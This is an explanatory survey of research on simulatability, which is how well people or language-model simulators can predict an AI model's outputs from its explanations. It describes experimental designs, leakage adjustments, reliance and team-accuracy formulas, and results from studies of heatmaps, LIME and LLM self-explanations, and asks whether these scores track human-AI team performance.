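# Simulatability as a measure of explanation quality, and whether optimising for it improves human-AI team performance

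## What simulatability and team performance mean

Simulatability is how well someone can predict an AI model's output on an input, usually with the help of an explanation. Researchers use it to score explanations, because people who predict a model better after reading an explanation have learned something about the model from it. Many researchers also hope that people who learn about a model this way will make better decisions when they have its advice. Testing that requires a different experiment, one that measures team performance, the accuracy of the person and the model working together.

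Suppose a model recommends whether a bank should approve or refuse each loan application, and gives the loan officer a short explanation, such as that the applicant's debts are high relative to income. An evaluator could ask the officer what the model will recommend for an applicant, or whether the bank should grant the loan. The evaluator can check the first answer by running the model, but checking the second requires knowing whether the applicant would repay. The right answers can be opposites. If the model is about to refuse an applicant who would repay, an officer who understands the situation perfectly will predict a refusal and grant the loan.

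Experimenters have to take care to keep the two questions separate. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed people photographs of meals. They asked one group to predict the AI's decision on whether fat made up at least a given share of the nutrients on the plate ("What will the AI decide?"). They asked another group to judge the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation in view. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had people predict the answers of a language model, which the instructions called a robot, and told them to give the robot's answer and not their own.

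### Simulatability, from models to explanations

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, treated simulatability as a property of a model, independent of any explanation. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. A lending scorecard with five factors is simulatable because a loan officer can add up the points on paper.

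Lipton did not think that any type of model is automatically simulatable. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression (roughly, a weighted sum of facts about the applicant) and cites interpretability as a reason. But nobody could work through a weighted sum with thousands of terms in a reasonable time, and a deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a small neural network. With trees, following one prediction is also different from understanding the whole model. The officer might easily trace one applicant's path through a tree that is far too big to take in whole. Lipton did not specify what counts as a "reasonable time", but thought the limits of human cognition would keep disagreement about it within a few orders of magnitude.

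No large neural network could meet that standard. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed a less demanding one, in which people are given an explanation and scored on what they can do with it. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In their version of counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different one. For example, the officer would have to say what would turn this refusal into an approval.

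Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, reversed this second task because collecting people's own edits is hard at scale. In their version, the experimenter changes the input, and the person predicts the new output after seeing the model's output and explanation for the original input. Later work mostly uses this version, and "counterfactual simulation" now usually refers to it.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader should then expect the model to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the model is right about penguins.

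Changing the input also guards against label leakage, which happens when an explanation reveals the output to be predicted without conveying how the model works. For example, the explanation "This applicant's debts are too high for approval" makes forward simulation trivial for that applicant, but it reveals much less about the model's output for an applicant with half the debts and a shorter job history.

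Whoever makes the prediction, a person or another model, is the simulator. A simulator's raw accuracy means little alone, because some models are easy to guess. If the bank's model approves 80% of applicants, a simulator who always answers "approve" scores 80% without any explanation. The usual remedy is to subtract:

simulation gain = prediction accuracy with the explanation − prediction accuracy without it

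Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, go a step further and divide the gain by the room there was for improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 80% to 86% is a gain of 6 points and a normalised gain of 0.3, since the explanation removed 30% of the simulator's errors. A rise from 50% to 56% is also a gain of 6 points, but a normalised gain of only 0.12. Both scores are negative if the explanation makes predictions worse. The normalised gain is noisy when the simulator was already nearly perfect, because the denominator is close to zero.

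### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations of explanations into three levels by how close they come to real use. In application-grounded evaluation, the closest level, the intended users do the real task or a shortened version of it. For example, loan officers decide on loan applications. Human-grounded evaluation, the middle level, uses people on a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. The researcher picks a formal property, such as how few factors a model uses, and treats it as a stand-in for quality.

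Forward and counterfactual simulation belong to the middle level. They stay there even when the participants are real loan officers, because predicting the model is not a loan officer's job. Buçinca and colleagues place simulation near the human-grounded level for the same reason, whether experts or lay people take part. When a language model replaces the person as simulator, the test belongs to the bottom level. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such stand-ins most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them.

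### Team accuracy and reliance

A decision task is the real question that the person must answer with the AI's advice available, and team accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. Team accuracy can go up a long way without making the team worth having. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, list an experiment by Lai and colleagues on spotting deceptive hotel reviews. People alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the model's help 74.6%, and the model alone 87.0%. Anyone who cared only about accuracy would have sent the people home. So Bansal and colleagues set a higher bar, complementary performance:

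team accuracy > the higher of (accuracy of the person alone, accuracy of the AI alone)

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) states an equivalent condition in terms of error, which is that the team's error must be lower than both the person's and the AI's. It also notes that with more than two options, a team can settle on an answer that neither member proposed. That cannot happen with approve-or-refuse decisions. The officer either follows the advice or reverses it, so it is easy to see where team accuracy comes from.

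The applications can be split into AI-right cases, where the advice is correct, and AI-wrong cases, where it is not. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance is accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) use these definitions in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, though they found that researchers still disagree about how to quantify appropriate reliance. They also distinguish reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. A person may have to follow a system without trusting it much.

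Suppose the model is right on 80 of 100 applications and the officer alone would be right on 75. With the advice in front of her, she accepts 76 of the 80 correct recommendations and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Her overreliance rate is 60% and her underreliance rate 5%. The team gets 76 + 8 = 84 right, which beats both members. It beats the model because she caught eight of its errors and spoiled only four of its correct answers. If p is the AI's accuracy, u the underreliance rate and o the overreliance rate, then for any two-way decision:

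team accuracy = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)(1 − o)

An explanation that only makes the officer more likely to agree with the model lowers u and raises o. Whether the team performs better depends on how much each changes and how often the model is right.

To calculate these rates, researchers often count a person as accepting advice whenever the final answer matches it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that this does not distinguish people who relied on the AI from people who would have reached the same answer alone.

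### Faithfulness, plausibility and verifiability

Other measures describe the explanation itself. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a text generator trained to imitate human-written explanations may produce very convincing ones with no guarantee that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend could mistake a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's real reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that plausibility doesn't depend on the model being correct either. Researchers typically measure plausibility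 by asking people, or by checking whether an explanation highlights the same words that people would.

Simulatability overlaps with faithfulness. Chen, Zhong and colleagues call it a special case of faithfulness in which a human must make the predictions from the explanation. A printout of all the model's weights is perfectly faithful, but a loan officer could not use it to predict the model's decisions. Mayne and colleagues drop the human requirement and measure faithfulness by simulation gain, with language models as the simulators.

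Verifiability is how far an explanation lets the person check whether the advice is correct. An explanation that points the officer to a missed payment on page three of a bank statement has high verifiability, because she can check that page. It may still give her little idea of how the model will treat the next applicant.

### The case for simulatability as a proxy

Evaluators who skip the decision task often ask people whether an explanation seems good, but people can like an explanation and learn nothing from it. Predictions can be scored as right or wrong, and Hase and Bansal treat the ability to predict a model's outputs on new inputs as a sign that a person understands why the model produces them. They found no evidence that people's ratings of explanations tracked how well they predicted the model's outputs. Chen, Zhong and colleagues also found no correlation between an explanation's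 plausibility and how accurately people could predict the model from it.

Simulatability can also be measured without a correct answer to the underlying question. This matters in lending, where the bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays and never learns whether a refused applicant would have. The model's output, however, is available at once for any application, including invented ones. Simulatability can also be measured on questions that have no agreed answer. Mayne and colleagues included moral dilemmas about self-driving cars in their tests, and could score predictions of what a model would choose without deciding what it should choose.

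Simplified tests are also cheaper to run. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that lay people can take them, so researchers can recruit from a larger pool and don't have to pay experts. Buçinca and colleagues recruited 200 people online for their prediction task at two dollars each, and a session of 24 questions took seven minutes on average. An experiment with 200 loan officers and real applications would cost much more.

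The score can also be compared across very different kinds of explanation. A rule list, a set of highlighted words and a paragraph of prose can all be judged by whether they help people predict the model, which let Hase and Bansal put five methods on one scale. The measure also doesn't depend on the model making mistakes. Mayne and colleagues argue that tests built around reasoning errors or susceptibility to adversarial prompts stop being informative as models improve, while simulation gain remains usable.

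The argument linking simulatability to decisions relies on what psychologists call a mental model, a person's working picture of how a system behaves. Chen, Zhong and colleagues argue that a correct picture of what an AI can and cannot do lets people use it without misusing or overtrusting it. Suppose the officer has learned from explanations that the bank's model gives heavy weight to time in the current job. Then a surgeon applies, having finished her training last month and just started her first permanent post. The officer can foresee the refusal, see that the rule makes no sense for this applicant, and overrule it. Bansal and colleagues describe the same hope, that an explanation will help people know when to follow the AI and when to be sceptical.

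But the officer used two kinds of knowledge there. She foresaw the refusal because she understood the model, and she overruled it because she knew something about surgeons. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) formalises this distinction. It uses f for the rule that gives the true answer to each case, g for the model's rule, and z for whether the two differ. A simulation test measures how well a person knows g. According to the paper, loan officers mainly need to know f. In a decision task the officer can already see the model's recommendation, so being able to predict it doesn't directly help her. She has to judge whether the recommendation is wrong, which is z.

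Using simulatability as a proxy for team performance therefore means assuming that better prediction of the model leads to better decisions. For choosing between explanations, it would be enough if the one with the larger simulation gain also produced the higher team accuracy, even if the two scores rose by different amounts. Doshi-Velez and Kim left this link as an open problem, asking what a simplified task must preserve to keep the essence of the real one.

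Some researchers already assume that more simulatable explanations are more useful to people, though this is unsettled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a positive correlation between simulatability and people's evaluations of how useful explanations are, and on that basis uses an automated simulator's scores to estimate usefulness to humans. Simulatability has also become a training target. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model for written reasoning that lets a simulator predict its answers to changed questions. Their goal is faithful reasoning, which a simulation score measures fairly directly. A developer who used the same reward to get better loan decisions would also be assuming that simulatable explanations are more useful.

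## How to test whether people can predict a model

An improvement in how well people predict a model is evidence about an explanation only if the explanation caused it. People also predict a model better after practice, or because they know the right answer and the model usually gives it, or because the explanation reveals the output. Hase and Bansal designed their 2020 experiment to rule out these causes, and later experimenters have copied parts of it and tried to fix others.

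### The test step by step

Their models did two jobs. One was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other was to take a table of facts about a person and predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The forward simulation test had four phases:

1. The participant studies 16 examples, each with the true answer and the model's output but no explanation.
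2. With the examples out of sight, the participant predicts the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. The participant returns to the same 16 examples, which now come with explanations.
4. The participant predicts the model's output on the new inputs again, still without explanations for them.

The simulation gain is accuracy in phase 4 minus accuracy in phase 2. The examples and the test inputs are the same both times, so Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations.

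The counterfactual version has two rounds and requires participants to remember less. In both rounds, they see the original input, its true answer and the model's output while predicting the output on the changed input. The second round adds the explanation. For the film reviews, a program made the changed versions by swapping a few words for related ones. "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" became a "teary" film that was "vibrant with devoid events". This wording is unnatural, but the model still produces an output for it, and Hase and Bansal wanted to cover all of the model's possible behaviour.

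### Four controls and the errors they prevent

Many explanations can leak the label. LIME, one of the methods in the experiment, reports the model's predicted probability, so a participant who sees a LIME explanation beside the test input can copy the answer. Hase and Bansal therefore kept the explained cases separate from the test cases, which three earlier studies had not done. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that using language models in place of people adds another problem, because they can bypass the explanation.

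The unexplained examples in phase 1 provide a baseline. Anyone who studies 16 reviews along with the model's outputs will learn some of the patterns in them, even without explanations. An experimenter who tested people only after phase 3 would attribute all of that learning to the explanations. According to Hase and Bansal, no earlier evaluation had compared explained examples with the same examples without explanations.

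They also balanced the test inputs so that the model was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. This deals with participants who answer the underlying question instead of predicting the model. In normal use, the review model was right 80.93% of the time. On an ordinary sample of reviews, a participant who ignored the model and correctly judged whether each review was positive would therefore match the model's answers about 81% of the time, and would seem to understand the model very well.

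People do make mistakes, of course. Let p be the AI's accuracy, as before, and let h be the person's own accuracy on the underlying question. If their errors are unrelated and there are two possible answers, then:

match rate = p × h + (1 − p) × (1 − h)

| Person's own accuracy (h) | Match rate, ordinary sample (p = 81%) | Match rate, balanced sample (p = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 81% | 50% |
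| 90% | 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 69% | 50% |

The ordinary sample can also produce a false simulation gain. An explanation that draws attention to the telling words in a review might raise the person's own accuracy from 80% to 90%. The match rate on the ordinary sample would rise by 6 points, even though the person had learned nothing about the model. It would not change on the balanced sample.

Even on a balanced test, people can score above 50% without knowing anything about the model, because their errors are often related to the model's. A sarcastic review, for example, may fool both. The baseline round helps here too, since it measures how well people predict the model before they see any explanations. Balancing the test also means that participants see a model that is wrong far more often than it would be in use. Hase and Bansal told participants about the balance and checked that they understood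 it.

For the counterfactual version, they gave each changed input a 50% chance of keeping the original output. Otherwise a participant could do well by repeating the output already on the page, which Hong and Roth call anchoring.

Lastly, participants had to give an answer for every input. If they could skip inputs, someone given a rule that covers only 5 inputs in 100 could answer just those five and score 100%. Requiring an answer every time makes the score reflect how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers.

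### What the experiment found

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took the test twice, with a different method and type of data each time. The experiment yielded 39 usable tests and 2,166 responses.

Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, runs the model on them, and fits a weighted sum to the outputs. For LIME, participants saw five features of the input, such as words in a review, each with a weight showing how strongly it pushed the output up or down. Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model will very probably give the same output. The decision boundary method lists small edits that would flip the output. The prototype method shows a typical example that the model treats as most similar to the input. The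 composite combines all four.

The table gives the simulation gains in percentage points. The first two columns pool both versions of the test, and the last two pool both types of data. Asterisks mark results statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Method | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | +11.25* | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
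| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | +9.53* |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Only two of the 20 gains are distinguishable from zero at the 95% level, and chance alone would produce about one. The 95% confidence intervals extend roughly 8 to 13 points either side of each estimate, so LIME's true effect on tabular data could be as small as 2 points or as large as 20. A real gain of 5 points would have been hard to detect with so few participants, so the experiment does not establish that the other methods are useless.

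The prototype result needs another caveat because people who saw prototypes were predicting a different model from those who saw LIME. LIME, Anchor and the decision boundary method can explain any existing model, but the prototype method is itself a model that produces its own explanations.

One question may show why explanations so often failed. When "bittersweet" became "teary" in the review above, the model's output flipped from positive to negative. Anchor explained the original output by the presence of "bittersweet", so participants couldn't use its explanation to predict the output for a review without that word. LIME gave only tiny weights to the words that changed, so its explanation didn't suggest a flip. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct after people had seen explanations. Hase and Bansal concluded that better methods would have to distinguish factors that are sufficient for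 an output from those that are necessary.

They had more success with "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the model had classified as positive. The changed version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment". LIME's weights showed that those two words were responsible for the positive output, and the prototype was another review that criticised a film and then partly excused it. Among people who saw LIME or prototypes, correct answers rose from 3 out of 6 to 5 out of 6.

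### Later designs

Some of Hase and Bansal's participants struggled to remember in phase 4 what they had learned in phase 3. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, reduced this problem by giving people one test question after every two training examples. Their models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake, a task on which people are only about 60% accurate. They chose this task because people have few preconceptions about the right answer that they could confuse with the model's. According to the formula above, when h is 50%, the match rate is 50% whatever the model's accuracy, so a question that people can't answer gives much the same protection as a balanced sample.

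None of the explanations that Arora and colleagues tested clearly helped people predict either model. People who saw the weights of a simple word-weighting model during training predicted its outputs with 54.5% accuracy, compared with 53.1% for people who saw no explanations. The other model, built on the neural language model BERT, classified reviews correctly 89.8% of the time, and people who saw no explanations predicted its outputs with 57.1% accuracy. Someone who judged the reviews with 60% accuracy and gave those judgements as predictions would match this model about 58% of the time, so this group may have learned almost nothing about it.

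But Arora and colleagues also asked participants to edit each review so that the model became less confident in its output, and some explanations did help with this task. On test reviews for the simple model, people who had trained with the word weights cut its confidence by 8.9 points on average, compared with 5.9 for the others. For the BERT model, weights from a simpler model trained to imitate it helped, but popular methods such as LIME made no difference. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few of a model's associations without knowing how they combine into an output, which is partial knowledge that a simulation test would miss.

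Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, raised two objections to Hase and Bansal's design. The explanations always came in the later rounds, so practice could account for some of the gain. Participants also saw the true answers, which users of a real system rarely have. The first objection is fair, but practice can't have added much to every gain, since many were close to zero or negative.

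Their own experiment, with 1,150 participants, avoided the problem by using a different group of people for each condition. Participants learned from photographs with heatmaps showing which areas had influenced an image classifier, then predicted its output on new photographs without heatmaps. The classifier was right on half of the images. A control group trained with heatmaps that carried no information about the classifier, so that every group had heatmaps to look at.

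The heatmaps helped people predict a classifier that told huskies from wolves, where the aim was to spot a bias. They also helped with a classifier that identified leaves, a task untrained people cannot do. They did not help people predict the failures of a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. If an evaluator had tested only one of these tasks, their conclusion about whether heatmaps work would have depended on which one they chose.

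Written explanations have done better in recent tests. Hong and Roth gave people 50 yes/no questions, each with seven changed versions, and found that GPT-4's explanations made them better at predicting its answers. How much they improved depended heavily on how the experimenters had changed the question, for example by turning "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?" or by adding a relevant fact. This makes it hard to compare simulation gains between experiments that changed their inputs in different ways.

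In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 29 people predict an AI agent's next move in a simulated search-and-rescue mission, before and after reading an explanation. The researchers approximated the agent's behaviour with a decision tree, extracted the rules behind a given move, and had a language model put them into plain English. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with these explanations as without any, and people predicted about as well as they did with explanations by a human expert. They predicted much worse with explanations that a language model wrote from a record of the agent's situations and moves.

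### How faithful an explanation has to be

Researchers often score explanations for faithfulness by computer and assume that higher scores mean better understanding. Colin and colleagues found that these scores did not predict which heatmaps helped people. But their heatmaps came from different methods, so they also differed in appearance and complexity. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues isolated faithfulness, which they call correctness, in an experiment with 200 people. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan.

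Participants saw a jagged curve and predicted whether an AI would assign it to class A or class B. Each curve was random except for one short stretch, which held a peak in class A and a valley in class B. A heatmap marked this stretch, which was hard to pick out by eye because the random part had peaks and valleys of similar size. The heatmap could stay on screen during the test without leaking the label, because it showed people where to look but not whether the stretch held a peak or a valley.

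Baer and colleagues generated the curves and classifications themselves instead of using an AI model, so they knew exactly what a perfect heatmap would highlight and could shift it sideways by a set amount. In the four groups, the highlighted area overlapped the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each participant predicted the classifications of 20 training curves, with feedback after each prediction, and then 20 test curves without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

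| Overlap with the true area | Mean prediction accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% overlap than at 100% or 85%. It hardly changed between 70% and 55%, and the data ruled out a further drop of 10 points or more. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, because the data fit anything from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 2. The difference between 100% and 85% overlap matters for anyone choosing between explanation methods, because real methods could plausibly differ by about this much.

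The average scores obscure large differences between people. With perfect heatmaps, 23 of 51 people got at least 80% of the test curves right, while many others stayed near chance. Fewer people worked out the rule when the heatmaps were less faithful, and nobody in the 70% and 55% groups scored above 75%. Even with a perfect heatmap, people had to infer the rule themselves. When asked what the AI was using, 23 people across all the groups described only the highlighted areas, not the shape of the curve.

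Participants who predicted well did not always describe the rule correctly. Of the 23 high scorers with perfect heatmaps, 12 correctly described peaks and valleys, 9 described something else and 2 reported no pattern. Some may have known the rule but struggled to explain it, since abstract curves are hard to put into words. Baer and colleagues treat prediction as one component of understanding and as a minimal requirement for a useful explanation.

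The design lacks a baseline by Hase and Bansal's standards because every group had a heatmap, so it can't show whether the poorer heatmaps misled people or merely failed to help them. The simulated AI was also never wrong, so learning to predict the model was the same as learning the task. A real model might follow a bad rule, and a faithful explanation of that rule would be wrong about the task.

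### Feeling able to predict and being able to

People's ratings of their own understanding are an unreliable guide to how well they can predict a model, though asking is far quicker than testing. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 59% of people with perfect heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% and 37% of people in the 70% and 55% groups, even though both groups predicted barely better than chance. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmaps were perfect, but in most other cases there was almost no correlation.

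Hase and Bansal asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, whether an explanation revealed why the system "thought what it did", and found no clear link between these ratings and prediction accuracy. For text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The composite explanations were among the highest rated but produced no clear gain. Zhang and colleagues' participants, on average, liked the explanations written from raw records about as much as the ones that helped them predict far better. In interviews, some said they had noticed that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but had still liked it at least as much.

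Such mismatches may occur because the ratings didn't measure whether people felt able to predict the system. A person can find an explanation satisfying without feeling this way. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a questionnaire about this feeling. People rate six statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", from 1 to 7.

They tried it on 200 people with a simple program that classified restaurant reviews by adding up word scores. The program made systematic mistakes, such as classifying "Wasn't good..." as positive. Participants saw 20 of its outputs, half of them wrong, then predicted its output on new sentences and filled in the questionnaire. Some saw no explanations, while others saw the importance of each word as a heatmap or a bar chart. For some participants who saw no explanations, the researchers added random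 noise to the word scores, which made the program less predictable.

People who saw heatmaps felt more able to predict the program than people who saw bar charts of the same numbers, but they did not predict it better. Noise made predictions clearly worse, but people felt just as able to predict. Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants could easily judge the reviews themselves and mistook that for knowing what the program would do. In a separate study with made-up rules for classifying coloured shapes, where people could not rely on such judgement, how able they felt to predict the system did vary with how predictable it was.

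People who felt more able to predict the program were moderately better at it in a statistical model that allowed for curved relationships and accounted for trust and other factors, although the simple correlation between this feeling and prediction accuracy was only 0.05. People who trusted the program more were worse at predicting it.

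## How to use language models in place of people in simulation tests

The experiments described so far needed from a few dozen to more than a thousand people to compare a handful of explanations. Language models can make the same predictions far more cheaply, so most researchers who test written explanations now use one as the simulator. Mayne and colleagues tested explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of original and changed inputs. Five language models made each prediction with and without the explanation, for a total of 1.26 million predictions. By comparison, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) acted as the simulators themselves for part of *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, and their 1,800 responses covered less than 1% of their data.

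A model can also start each prediction afresh, so practice can't inflate the gain.

### The test in symbols

Hong and Roth (2026) set out the usual procedure in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. Let M be the model under test, x the original input, y = M(x) its output, e the explanation of that output, and x′ the changed input. The simulator P predicts the model's output on x′ twice:

without the explanation: ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′)

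with the explanation: ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

The experimenter then runs the model on x′ to find its actual output, y′ = M(x′), and checks both predictions against it.

In an example from Chen, Zhong and colleagues, x is the question "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" GPT-4 answered "yes" and explained that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, for religious reasons. The changed question asks whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca. A simulator that relies on the explanation will predict "yes" again, but GPT-4 answered "no". If the simulator had predicted "no" before seeing the explanation, the explanation has turned a right prediction into a wrong one, and the case scores −1. A case scores +1 if the explanation corrects a wrong prediction, and 0 if the prediction is right both times or wrong both times. The simulation gain is the average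 of these scores.

### Adjusting for label leakage

Changing the input is one defence against label leakage, but Hase and colleagues needed another because they wanted to score explanations on the original input. Their tasks were answering multiple-choice questions about common sense and judging whether one sentence in a pair follows from the other. They couldn't discard the explanations that leaked, because by their simulator's estimate about 85% of human-written explanations for the multiple-choice questions and about 97% of those for the sentence pairs gave the answer away. They also didn't consider leakage a fault in itself, since they wanted to know whether an explanation conveyed anything besides the answer.

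To calculate leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), the simulator first tries to predict the output from the explanation alone, without the input. If it succeeds, the explanation counts as leaking. The researcher then works out the simulation gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and gives the two equal weight:

LAS₁ = average of [c(x, e) − c(x)] over the leaking cases

LAS₀ = average of [c(x, e) − c(x)] over the non-leaking cases

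LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Here c(x, e) is 1 if the simulator predicts correctly from the input and the explanation, and 0 if not. c(x) is defined the same way for predictions from the input alone. Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations from the bank's model leak and raise the simulator's accuracy by 20 points, while the other 10 lower it by 10 points. The ordinary simulation gain is 17 points, but LAS is 5.

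Adjusting for leakage can reverse the assessment of a model's explanations. Given one model's explanations, the simulator predicted 93.7% of that model's outputs on the sentence pairs, but the model's LAS was −15.8 because its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the simulator. Human-written explanations scored +4.3 on the same task. However, LAS gives leaking and non-leaking explanations equal weight, so when 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% determine half the score, and a few odd cases can change it a lot.

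### Scoring the explanations that language models write

Chen, Zhong and colleagues adapted counterfactual simulation to the explanations that language models write for their own answers. A language model invents several changed questions that the explanation ought to settle. For each one, the simulator works out which answer the explanation implies, or says that it implies none. Two scores come out of this:

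precision = share of the settled questions on which the model gives the implied answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between the settled questions

Generality matters because a narrow explanation can be precise without being very informative. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it lets people answer a wider variety of questions.

Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% when there were two possible answers. The researchers checked that the score could detect bad explanations by making a model justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

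Mayne and colleagues point out that precision has no baseline, and they also object to some of the invented questions. In one case, a model had compared the weights of a hummingbird and a pea, and the changed question asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A simulator can't answer without knowing what the model believes about dollar bills, which the explanation doesn't mention. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by taking both inputs from real data. For most of their tasks, the changed input was another person from the same dataset, such as a heart patient who differed from the first in at most two recorded features.

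### Whether models' explanations of themselves help

Explanations from all 18 models in that study helped the simulators, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. The gains depended heavily on the subject, averaging 6% of the possible improvement on moral dilemmas and 43% on diabetes diagnoses.

In 6% to 15% of the cases in these averages, depending on the model, all five simulators saw the explanation and still predicted wrongly. In one dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

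Hong and Roth have run two studies. The earlier one, described in the previous section, used yes/no questions on general knowledge, and the later one used 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. Both compared chain-of-thought explanations, in which the model reasons step by step before answering, with post-hoc explanations, which it writes after answering. The later study also tested explanations naming the sentence or word in the passage that had most influenced the answer.

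| Test | Simulator | Explanation | Simulation gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular data and moral dilemmas (Mayne and colleagues) | Five language models | Models' own explanations | 3.8 to 10.8 |
| Yes/no questions (Hong and Roth) | Weaker language model | Chain-of-thought | 30.2 |
| | | Post-hoc | 31.5 |
| | Stronger language model | Chain-of-thought | 14.9 |
| | | Post-hoc | 15.6 |
| | 28 people | Both kinds pooled | 2.0 |
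| Wikipedia passages (Hong and Roth) | GPT-5 mini | Chain-of-thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| | | Post-hoc | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| | | Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| | | Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The two studies by Hong and Roth had different results for chain-of-thought explanations, which had no advantage on the yes/no questions and a very large one on the passages. One likely reason is that reasoning about a passage often includes facts that are relevant to other questions about the same passage. In one case, the changed question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the simulator predicted a date. With the model's reasoning, which included the fact that the passage mentioned only an Office of *Western* Medicine, the simulator correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. But the explanation had given the simulator a fact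 about the passage, which would help it predict any model that read carefully.

A test with swapped explanations supports this reading. When Hong and Roth used the reasoning of one model, Llama, to predict the answers of the other two, the gain averaged 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself. Mayne and colleagues similarly replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain, originally between 30% and 36%, fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Models' own explanations did consistently better, so they seem to carry some information that another model's explanation lacks. But roughly nine-tenths of the gain remained after the swap. Models that agree on an answer may also share their reasons for it, so the remaining gain may still be relevant to how the model works. However, because so much of the gain doesn't depend on the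 model explaining itself, a large simulation gain is weak evidence that a model has special insight into itself.

The gap between people and models in the yes/no study matters more if the goal is to help people. Participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is 14 more correct predictions out of 700 and may be due to chance, but their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Some explanations misled them. One participant read an explanation comparing mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and wrongly inferred what the model would say about police officers.

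The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the participants saw explanations from GPT-4 only, while the figures for the language models average over explanations from three models. The language models could also decline to predict, whereas people had to guess. An explanation can therefore raise a language model's overall accuracy just by making it answer more often. Even so, an evaluator who had run only the automated test would have expected a far larger benefit than people got.

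### When the simulator does the task itself

People in a simulation test may rely on their own knowledge of the world, a problem that Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) also raise in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* A language model may do the same, since it can often do the task given to the model under test.

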